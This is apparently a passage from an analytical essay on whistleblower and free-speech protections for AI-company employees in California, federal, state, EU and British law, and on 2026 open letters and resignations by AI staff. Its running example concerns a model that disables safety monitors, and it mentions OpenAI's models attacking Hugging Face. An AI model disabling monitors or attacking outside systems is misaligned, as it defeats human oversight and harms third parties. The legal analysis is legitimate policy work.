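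Section 1107.1 also lacks section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee who has to describe how the monitor works to explain the danger is safer if she can rely on SB 53.

### Where a report can go in California

A covered employee may take her report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means the state's or the country's, but this makes little practical difference because the U.S. Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. More importantly, Luskin and LawAI both point out that a member of Congress may not count as a federal authority. The law does not expressly protect going to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

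She may also use the state's whistleblower hotline. According to the committee's analysis, the older law that set up the hotline requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, although LawAI complains that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement. Confidentiality after that review is less certain.

A warning about a danger that breaks no law may also reach people who can do little about it. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, two campaigners for AI whistleblowers, cites a survey in which every respondent from the leading developers had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer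 a whistleblower group's survey may be unusually distrustful, but officials do need someone who understands monitors to investigate one that failed. The Attorney General's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A manager therefore cannot lawfully keep the engineer's concern from the board by refusing to forward it. But the board might not hear of it for three months, and the company could have released the model by then.

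An employee may use this channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause, a higher standard. LawAI describes someone who honestly reports a weakly supported fear, loses her anonymity and then loses her job. She would have used the channel correctly but would have no claim under SB 53. The law does not forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, and on a small team that may not be difficult.

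If the company retaliates, a judge can issue a temporary order against it if there is reasonable cause to believe that it broke the law. The judge must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. An appeal does not suspend the order. The order might keep the engineer in her job while the case continues, which could matter more to her than money. The $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5 is negligible for a company with revenue in the billions. LawAI contrasts it with the maximum of $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay and damages, although she notes that employees can also sue under California's older court-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy.

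### Which companies SB 53 covers

On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The count relied on public information about computing power, which most developers do not disclose. Anthropic had published a compliance framework for SB 53 the month before, so it evidently expected the law to apply to it.

By December 2026 the law almost certainly covered Google and Meta as well. A company qualifies as soon as it begins training a large enough model, and models had grown considerably during the year. Google, Meta and Anthropic are far above the revenue threshold, and xAI probably is too once its affiliates' revenue is included. Employees of smaller companies that adapt other developers' models generally have only the protection of section 1102.5. Both sections are part of California's employment law, so they offer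 little to the same companies' employees in London or New York.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced with three Democrats and two other Republicans, would apply nationwide. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would protect them for reporting a security failure that might let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

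In a separate post, LawAI considers the coverage of lawful dangers the bill's most important feature. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so an engineer could report the near-certain accident that would kill 40 people. But the company must also have failed to respond appropriately. In the monitor example, the manager did respond, by reading the test result and deciding that the remaining safeguards were good enough. The engineer would need a reasonable belief that this response was inadequate, which she could support by showing that nobody had tested the remaining safeguards against a model that disables monitors.

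The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with power to address the problem. It would not protect disclosures to the press. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support group for AI insiders, proposes on its website that the bill also protect public disclosure where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. The bill lacks California's phrase about job duties, so courts would have to decide whether a report the engineer was paid to write is protected.

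An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful employee would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If she earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, the double back pay alone would come to $1.2 million. The bill leaves open how to count unvested equity. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

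Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but that period applies to lawsuits. The bill takes its procedure for the initial complaint from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. An employee who spent a year deciding whether to file could miss that deadline without realizing it.

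In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows that legislators were still negotiating the defence bill's final contents on 1 December. So neither version was law at the beginning of December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

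Existing federal law protects only some disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, may protect employees of listed companies who report that their company deceived investors. It could protect an engineer at Google or Meta who reported that the company had told shareholders a model was safe when it knew otherwise.

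Another proposal, a bipartisan House draft called the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues say the draft contains its own whistleblower protections. It could displace those in California's SB 53, depending on whether the final text treats them as AI law or employment law.

### New York and Illinois

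New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. San Francisco Public Press reports that it leaves whistleblower protection to the state's existing employment law, which is an advantage for whistleblowers. The employment law protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is lawful and the harm would be far below SB 53's threshold. It also covers former employees and many contractors. Employees must usually try in good faith to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger.

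Illinois's own frontier-AI law, SB 315, passed in 2026 and is notable mainly for requiring annual independent audits. Apart from any whistleblower protections in SB 315, the state's general whistleblower statute has since 2025 protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to the public. Sayidali and colleagues therefore overstate slightly in calling New York the only state that protects reports of more than legal violations. Both states have found a broader standard workable for ordinary employers, which weakens the case that AI companies need a narrower one.

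### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of the fields the directive lists. Since August 2026 those fields have expressly included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

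The requirement of a breach covers more conduct than section 1102.5 because the AI Act makes more conduct unlawful. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A company that released a model knowing its monitor was broken might violate the duty to reduce risk. In California the same release could be lawful if the company had followed its own framework and described it accurately.

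A worker may report inside the company or go directly to a public authority, which normally has three months to tell her what it has done. The authority for general-purpose models is the European Commission's AI Office, which has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if they cannot find an expert authority at home. This could be risky, because national courts in Europe enforce the directive and would probably not help an engineer dismissed in California by a Californian company. The AI Office is also not on SB 53's list of recipients.

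Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | Any employee | A violation of law | Public agencies and inquiries, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | Penalty of up to $10,000, other remedies, legal fees |
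| SB 53 | Covered employees | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people with authority inside the company | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
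| New York | Current and former employees, many contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A superior or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | A breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The company, a public authority, or the public under conditions | Interim relief and compensation under national law |

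### Disclosure to the press in Europe

The EU directive protects public disclosure in two situations. In the first, the person has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the deadline, which for the authority is three months, or six in justified cases. In the second, she goes straight to the public because she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage; that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation; or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

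The Right to Warn letter lacked a rule for deciding when other processes have failed, and these conditions partly supply one. An employee whose report has gone unanswered for three months does not have to argue about whether she has waited long enough, though she may still have to argue about whether any action the authority took was appropriate. For AI, the exception for irreversible damage could matter most, since it would probably protect an employee who disclosed an unlawful plan to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

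The European Court of Human Rights offers separate protection. It is not an EU court, and it hears claims against the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, including Britain. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, had given a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were interfering in criminal cases against police officers. The office dismissed him. The court held that this violated his freedom of expression, and it set out six matters to weigh:

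1. whether he had another effective way to get the wrong corrected;
2. the public interest in the information;
3. whether the information was authentic;
4. the harm that the disclosure did to the employer;
5. whether he acted in good faith;
6. how severe the punishment was.

All six criteria favored Guja. Moldova had no procedure for such reports, and his superior had known of the letters for about six months without acting. The letters were genuine, he had no personal motive, and he had received the heaviest penalty available.

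In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the court applied these criteria to a private company. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. The documents revealed nothing illegal, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The European court ruled for him by twelve votes to five. It held that the public interest can justify disclosing conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, or information that contributes to a serious public debate, although such disclosures carry less weight than evidence of a crime. It also held that judges must weigh the disclosure's benefit to the public against all the harm it causes, including harm to the employer's clients.

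*Halet* could help a European engineer whose company had made a dangerous but lawful decision. If she gave a journalist the test report on the failed monitor, her case would probably be strong on authenticity and public interest. It would be weaker on alternative channels if she had never tried the AI Office, and weaker on harm if the report showed attackers how to disable similar monitors. She could strengthen her case on harm by removing the technical details.

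Nobody can know in advance whether this protection will apply. Halet won about ten years after he disclosed the documents, having first lost in Luxembourg and in an earlier round at the European court. An engineer deciding whether to call a reporter could not safely rely on such a judgement, although it may restrain the national courts that hear her case first.

### How an employee proves retaliation

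Few employers say they dismissed someone for reporting a danger. They usually give another reason, which may be true, false or partly true, and they hold most of the evidence. SB 53 deals with this in two steps.

The employee must first show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's decision, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The report need not have been the only reason or even the main one. If she does, the burden shifts to the company, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action "for legitimate, independent reasons" even if she had never reported anything. Clear and convincing evidence must make the claim highly probable, which is a considerably higher standard than the employee's.

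California applies the same two steps to section 1102.5. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a whistleblower does not also have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The federal bill would adopt a very similar test from aviation law. Employees have less to prove under the EU directive, because once a person shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its actions.

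The U.S. Supreme Court considered the federal version of the test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research reports for UBS's clients and said that traders had pressed him to slant them. He told his supervisor, and the bank later dismissed him. The Court held unanimously that he had to prove only that his complaint had contributed to the dismissal, not that the bank meant to retaliate. An appeals court still threw out his jury verdict in 2025, ruling that the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely. Even with a favourable rule, a strong case can take more than a decade, as his did.

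OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 shows how such a case would depend on the reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company dismissed her within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The product was an "adult mode" for OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies having discriminated against anyone.

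If she sued, she would first need to show that she had made a protected disclosure. SB 53 would be a poor fit, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a chatbot's sexual content. Section 1102.5 would fit better if she had told her superiors that the product might break a law, such as one against sexual material involving children. Saying only that the launch was unwise would not be enough.

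She could then point to the timing. Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected reports, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Timing is useful but ambiguous evidence, because an executive dismissed soon after a dispute may have lost her job because of the dispute or because of a colleague's genuine complaint in the same month.

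OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. Several facts would matter a great deal:

- when the male employee complained, and whether that was before she objected to the launch;
- whether the people who investigated the complaint were independent of the people she had criticised;
- whether the company had dismissed other executives for similar conduct.

Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. That is true of outsiders, but the law would help the dismissed employee more than this suggests. Once she had shown that her objections played a part in the dismissal, she would not have to disprove the discrimination complaint. The public evidence does not settle which account is right, and a confidential settlement or private arbitration could keep the rest of the evidence from ever becoming public.

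## Public criticism by current and former staff

Whistleblower statutes protect people who report a danger or a breach of law to someone able to act on it. The best-known critics of 2026 instead mostly signed letters, posted their own estimates of the risk, or resigned and said why, and they revealed few facts the public did not already have. A company can rarely sue over an opinion that reveals no secret, but it can still dismiss the author unless another law forbids it.

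### Section 7 and complaints about the product

The main federal law that might forbid a company from firing an employee for public criticism is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Section 7 gives most private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". An activity is concerted if employees act together, or if one of them speaks for others or tries to get them to act. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven non-union workers who walked out because their machine shop was bitterly cold. An employee who loses her job over protected activity has six months to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, which can order the company to take her back and pay her lost wages.

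A researcher who posts alone and only for herself is not engaged in concerted activity. A letter with a thousand signatures plainly is concerted, but to be protected it must also concern the signatories' interests as employees. The Supreme Court read this requirement fairly broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), where it protected a union newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. It added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to qualify.

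Warnings about a dangerous product often fail this test. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), nurses at a nursing home phoned a New York State hotline to report excessive heat in the building. The board held that the Act did not protect the call, because the nurses made it for the residents' sake and not to improve their own working conditions. The heat presumably made their shifts unpleasant too, and a joint complaint about that would have had a much better chance of protection. The distinction makes sense in a statute about labour relations, but it favours the less public-spirited complaint. An engineer who says that her employer's model might kill strangers is in the nurses' position. Even if the model might kill her too, a danger she shares with everyone on Earth has little to do with her job.

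An employee who publicly warns of a danger has a stronger claim to legal protection if she can connect it to her working conditions. In *Valley Hospital Medical Center* (2007), the National Labor Relations Board protected a nurse who had said publicly that low staffing put patients at risk, because staffing was also a subject of dispute between the nurses and the hospital.

Employees with a real workplace grievance can still lose protection by attacking their employer's product. The rule comes from *Jefferson Standard*, a 1953 Supreme Court decision about a company that ran a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina. During a contract dispute, some of its technicians handed out leaflets in which they disparaged the station's programmes and equipment and asked whether the company considered Charlotte a second-class city. They did not mention the dispute. The Court called disloyalty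 an "elemental cause for discharge" and held that the company could fire the technicians responsible.

Under the modern version of the rule, public criticism must make its connection to a labour dispute clear, and it must not be too disloyal, reckless or knowingly false. A clear connection is not always enough. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), workers at a sandwich franchise put up posters suggesting that, because staff had no paid sick leave, customers might be eating food made by sick workers. The federal appeals court in St. Louis ruled that the franchise could fire the organisers for disparaging its food. An AI developer could argue the same about staff who said publicly that exhaustion had made their safety tests unreliable, and unfortunately its argument would be stronger if the warning were more alarming.

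The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees. Congress added this exclusion in 1947, largely because employers wanted supervisors' undivided loyalty, and in 1974 the Supreme Court confirmed that managers who make and carry out company policy have no section 7 rights either. Someone with "lead" in their job title may still count as an employee if they only give technical advice, but is probably a supervisor if they decide who works on what. Many of the safety staff whom journalists quote most therefore have no rights under section 7.

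The Right to Warn letter of 2024 would have had a better claim to protection under labor law than most later letters. It asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms and to stop retaliating against staff, and both concern conditions of employment. A letter about the pace of AI development concerns the signatories' work but not their terms of employment.

### Politics and private life under state law

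California's Labor Code offers more protection to people who speak about policy. Section 1101 bars employers from having any rule or policy that forbids employees to take part in politics or tends to control their political activities. Section 1102 forbids employers to threaten employees with dismissal to make them follow, or not follow, a particular line of political action. Neither section excludes managers. The California Supreme Court has read "political activities" to include the "espousal of a candidate or a cause", a phrase that CLEL quotes from *Gay Law Students* (1979). A petition for a law on AI safety would very likely qualify as political activity.

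An appeals court applied the sections to off-duty speech in *Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication* (2003), letting a newspaper editor sue over his claim that the paper had dismissed him for criticising a member of Congress on a radio programme. The employer's motive decides such cases. The engineer supports a cause if she writes that Congress should require outside audits of AI models, but if she writes that her company releases models too early, the company will say that it fired her for disparaging its product, not for her politics. Many posts do both, and it is unclear whether the sections protect them.

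Section 96(k), another California provision, lets the state's Labor Commissioner take up claims for wages lost because an employer punished lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the premises. Courts have held that the section only describes claims the commissioner may handle and creates no new right. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, cites two cases. In *Barbee* (2003), a supervisor lost his claim after his company dismissed him for dating a subordinate. In *Grinzi* (2004), a hospice dismissed a case manager on suspicion that she had joined a Ponzi scheme, and she could not rely on section 96(k) or on the First Amendment. Speaking off duty therefore gives employees little added protection when their speech is neither political nor about working conditions.

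New York's statute on off-duty political activity covers mainly running for office, campaigning and fundraising for candidates or parties. It probably wouldn't cover signing an open letter. CLEL calls the statute "thoroughly riddled with exceptions", including one for activity that creates a material conflict with the employer's proprietary or business interests.

Connecticut has gone furthest in protecting employees' speech. Section 31-51q of its General Statutes makes private as well as public employers liable for punishing an employee for exercising free-speech rights under the First Amendment or the state constitution. In effect, it gives private employees much of the protection that *Pickering* gave a public schoolteacher. Employees lose this protection if their speech substantially interferes with their job performance or their working relationship with the employer, and they may have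 to pay the employer's legal costs if they sue without substantial justification.

The Connecticut Supreme Court has also decided how the statute applies to people who are paid to give warnings. In 2012 it applied *Garcetti* to claims against private employers that rest on the First Amendment. In 2015, in *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors*, it refused to apply *Garcetti* to claims under the state constitution and adopted a test modelled on Justice Souter's exception for grave subjects. A safety engineer at a private company in Connecticut could therefore have a free-speech claim even over a report she was assigned to write. Few of the leading developers' staff work there, and no other state has an equally broad statute, but Connecticut has shown that a legislature can extend free-speech protection to private workplaces.

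The table applies these laws to three things that the engineer might publish, assuming that she is not a supervisor and reveals nothing confidential.

| What she publishes | Section 7 | California's sections 1101 and 1102 | Connecticut's statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post, on her own, that her company releases models too early | No protection | Doubtful | Probably protected, unless it disrupts her work |
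| A letter with colleagues saying that 80-hour weeks make testers miss failures | Probably protected, if it does not disparage the product too sharply | Doubtful, though section 232.5 may cover the facts about hours | Probably protected, with the same limit |
| Her signature on a petition for a federal AI whistleblower law | Probably protected, since the law would benefit employees | Very likely protected | Probably protected, with the same limit |

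Under British law, employees normally need a period of service before they can claim unfair dismissal, but not if the main reason for the dismissal was their political opinions or affiliation. The employer can still argue that the dismissal was reasonable.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was the largest public statement by AI staff that year, and signing it carried very little risk. The letter appeared in late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. It argued that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One early copy lists 1,171 signatories, and the count soon passed 1,200.

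The letter does not call for a slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises this wording because it let people sign even if they doubt that the time to slow down has come or disagree about how bad the danger is. He also takes the signatures as proof that many staff are "terrified", but the signatures do not prove this. A thousand signatures are good evidence that staff support preparing, but much weaker evidence that they share a forecast. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree in their own comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take.

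The signatories spoke partly as employees and partly as individuals. They present the letter as a statement from employees of AI companies, and the website lists most of the prominent signatories by job title, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. But a note below the names says that all comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views.

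*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports the employers' responses. OpenAI agreed that AI development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, although senior people at both had signed the letter. The note about personal capacity was useful to Meta because it let the company stay silent while its chief AI scientist's name was on the letter. The note meant much less at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed the letter and the company then welcomed it.

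Such a letter is a poor test of how much dissent a company tolerates. Its signatories asked nothing of the employers, whose leaders supported it. In California, sections 1101 and 1102 would very likely have protected a signatory whose boss disapproved, because the signatories were petitioning a government for a policy.

### The letters about the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon threatened to treat the company as a supply chain risk. In late February, hundreds of current Google and OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously, signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked the leaders of their own companies to stand with Anthropic and refuse the same demands.

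Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. Within days, after the government had turned against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement respected those limits. Many of the staff who had signed the letter doubted that it did. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Neither company is publicly known to have punished anyone over the letter or the brief.

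Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March over the Pentagon agreement. According to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026), she wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that had deserved more deliberation. She criticised how OpenAI had reached a decision that was already public, so she could explain herself fully without disclosing secrets.

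Those who stayed were in a weaker legal position than the July signatories, because their letter opposed a government policy, which is a political cause, but they also used it to tell their employers which customer to refuse. A company could plausibly say that management chooses the customers. Section 7 would give them little protection, because the letter was about what the military would do with the models and not about the signatories' working conditions. There were hundreds of them, and their companies could not easily replace them, which probably protected them more than any statute did. Curi reports that researchers at Anthropic also complicated its efforts to settle with the Pentagon, so staff views on military work constrained the company on both sides of the dispute.

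### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He accused OpenAI's staff of not grasping the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood them but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread, including his suggestion that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

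He told Mills (2026), in an interview in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity vested. He said that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI equity, but he had attacked that company as well. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later.

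That admission bears on whether he was a whistleblower, as the interview's headline calls him. He disclosed no specific wrongdoing, and a careful reader of the companies' own publications could have guessed nearly every fact he disclosed. He came closest to revealing something confidential when he wrote that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. Even that might breach the broadest confidentiality agreements, which cover internal discussions. But Anthropic would have looked foolish enforcing one, since he named nobody and the company's leaders had often said in public that AI could be catastrophic.

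Two people still at Anthropic backed Coxon the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks leads work on scalable oversight, or how to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) notes that he wrote in a personal capacity. He also said that many staff at AI developers desperately wanted to slow down.

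*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Anthropic did not immediately answer questions. Nothing public suggests that the company disciplined Hubinger or Marks. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and concludes that the dispute was never about the facts. That is roughly right, since both men thought the danger was real but disagreed about whether a responsible person should keep building despite it. This is a question of judgement, and outsiders can form a view on it too.

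VandeHei and Allen call these warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", yet think it would be reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. But outsiders can at least answer opinions given in public without needing secret documents. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), the security researcher Artem Dinaburg responds that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start.

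The law offered the three little protection. SB 53 does not protect posts on X. Section 7 excludes supervisors, which Hubinger and Marks may be, and in any case their warnings were about humanity, not their working conditions. California's sections on political activity might apply to a call for a ban on improving models, but merely estimating the chance of extinction is a prediction and not clearly a political cause. The three seem to have been safe because their chief executive agreed with them and their company needed them.

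### Speaking after leaving, and giving evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they dropped their general non-disparagement terms, so their main remaining claims against a critic who has resigned would be for breach of confidence and defamation. The First Amendment gives the critic some protection even when both parties are private, because a court that awards damages for speech is part of the government. Coxon's statement that two companies are irresponsible is an opinion that nobody could prove false. California also lets someone sued over speech on a public issue ask for early dismissal of a weak claim and recover legal fees.

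William Saunders testified to the US Senate after he had left OpenAI. El Observador recounts that he compared AI development to the Titanic, which needed lifeboats no matter how confident its builders were. A current employee who gave the same testimony would be at greater risk of retaliation. If her evidence disclosed a violation of law, section 1102.5 would protect it. If she only called for safety precautions, she would have to argue that her testimony was political activity under section 1102. She would have a stronger claim if her company fired her for refusing to lie. In *Petermann* (1959), a California appeals court let an employee of a union sue over his claim that the union had fired him for refusing to give false testimony to a legislative committee. The decision established the state's court-made exception for dismissals that violate public policy.

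### The restraint asked of civil servants

People who think safety staff should keep their opinions to themselves sometimes cite the rules for civil servants. Those rules differ considerably between the United States and Britain, and the American ones are less restrictive than many people assume.

The Hatch Act of 1939 bars federal employees in the executive branch from using their official authority to influence an election, raising money for parties or candidates, running for partisan office, or engaging in partisan activity on duty or in a government building. Since 1993 most of them have been free to campaign in their own time, but employees of agencies such as the FBI and career members of the Senior Executive Service may not take an active part in campaigns even off duty. A federal scientist who signed *Pacing the Frontier* at home would not have broken the Act, because the letter supported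 no party or candidate.

The UK Civil Service Code is stricter, requiring integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Officials must serve the government of the day "whatever its political persuasion" and behave so that a future government could trust them equally. Related rules keep senior officials out of national politics and limit what they may say publicly on politically controversial matters. A senior official who posted that her minister was gambling with the country's lives would break these rules even if she revealed no secrets.

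Such restraint exists because voters may replace the government while the officials stay. A new minister inherits staff she did not choose and must be able to trust them to work as hard for her as they did for her opponent. Citizens of every party also depend on the same officials and cannot file their taxes elsewhere. In 1973 the US Supreme Court upheld the Hatch Act on partly similar grounds, adding that the restrictions protect employees from superiors who might press them to campaign.

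Very little of this applies to an AI developer. Its staff do not have to serve rival leaders equally well as elections replace one with another. The company does not claim to be neutral either, since it lobbies for the laws it prefers. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group. If a company's president may spend millions on politics in his own name, impartiality is hardly a reason for its engineers to stay silent about politics.

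In return for their silence, most career civil servants in both countries are protected against arbitrary dismissal, and American ones also have the First Amendment. A private company that asked at-will employees for the same silence would be doing so without offering comparable protection.

Two parts of the civil-service ethic also apply at AI developers, because they do not depend on elections: advisers should speak frankly in private, and they should not then attack the decision in public. Managers need advisers who do both, and will stop consulting those who do not. This supports a modest restraint on anyone who personally advised on a decision, at least while she remains in that role and the danger is not grave. It does not justify silencing the many colleagues who had no part in advising on it.

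The British code's duty of objectivity carries over more fully. It requires officials to present evidence and options accurately, whatever answer they would prefer. People need to be able to trust a safety engineer's test results even when they disagree with her about AI policy. A manager may suspect her of exaggerating a failure if she campaigns for a ban, and an outsider may suspect her of playing one down if she owns valuable equity. Ordering her not to post would hide a bias towards exaggeration without removing it. The developer would do better to publish how she ran the test or have someone else repeat it.

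### "Views my own"

A disclaimer such as "views my own" is a reasonable way to tell readers that the company has not approved a statement. It does not legally protect the author from dismissal, and none of the statutes above requires one for protection. It also does not stop readers from caring about the author's job, which is usually why they are reading the statement.

No single label would have been accurate for Hubinger's whole reply, because he changed the capacity in which he spoke several times in a few sentences. He gave the estimate of more than 10% as his own, with the words "I personally think". When he wrote "we do not yet have a plan", he was describing work that he helps to lead, and "we" could only mean Anthropic or its field. He then added that he thought the risk from present models was low, "as we say in our latest Risk Report", citing an official company document in support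 of a personal post.

Journalists gave more weight to Hubinger's job than to the pronoun he used. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, called him "a serving executive" and described the reply as "the person responsible for the work describing its state". The first description seems inflated, since he leads a research team, and he is one of several people responsible for the work. But she was right that the sentence about the missing plan meant more coming from him than from a stranger. Hall observed that no public relations team would have approved that sentence. This is some evidence that Hubinger was not speaking for the company, and it is also part of the reason people believed him.

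American federal ethics rules are more precise than a disclaimer alone. An official who writes or speaks in a personal capacity may mention her title as one of several biographical details, if she gives it no more prominence than the others. In a scientific or professional journal, she may use it with a prominent disclaimer. The rule lets readers know where her expertise comes from and is meant to keep her from using the agency's authority. This balance is difficult to keep on X, where a reader may see one sentence under a headline that includes a job title.

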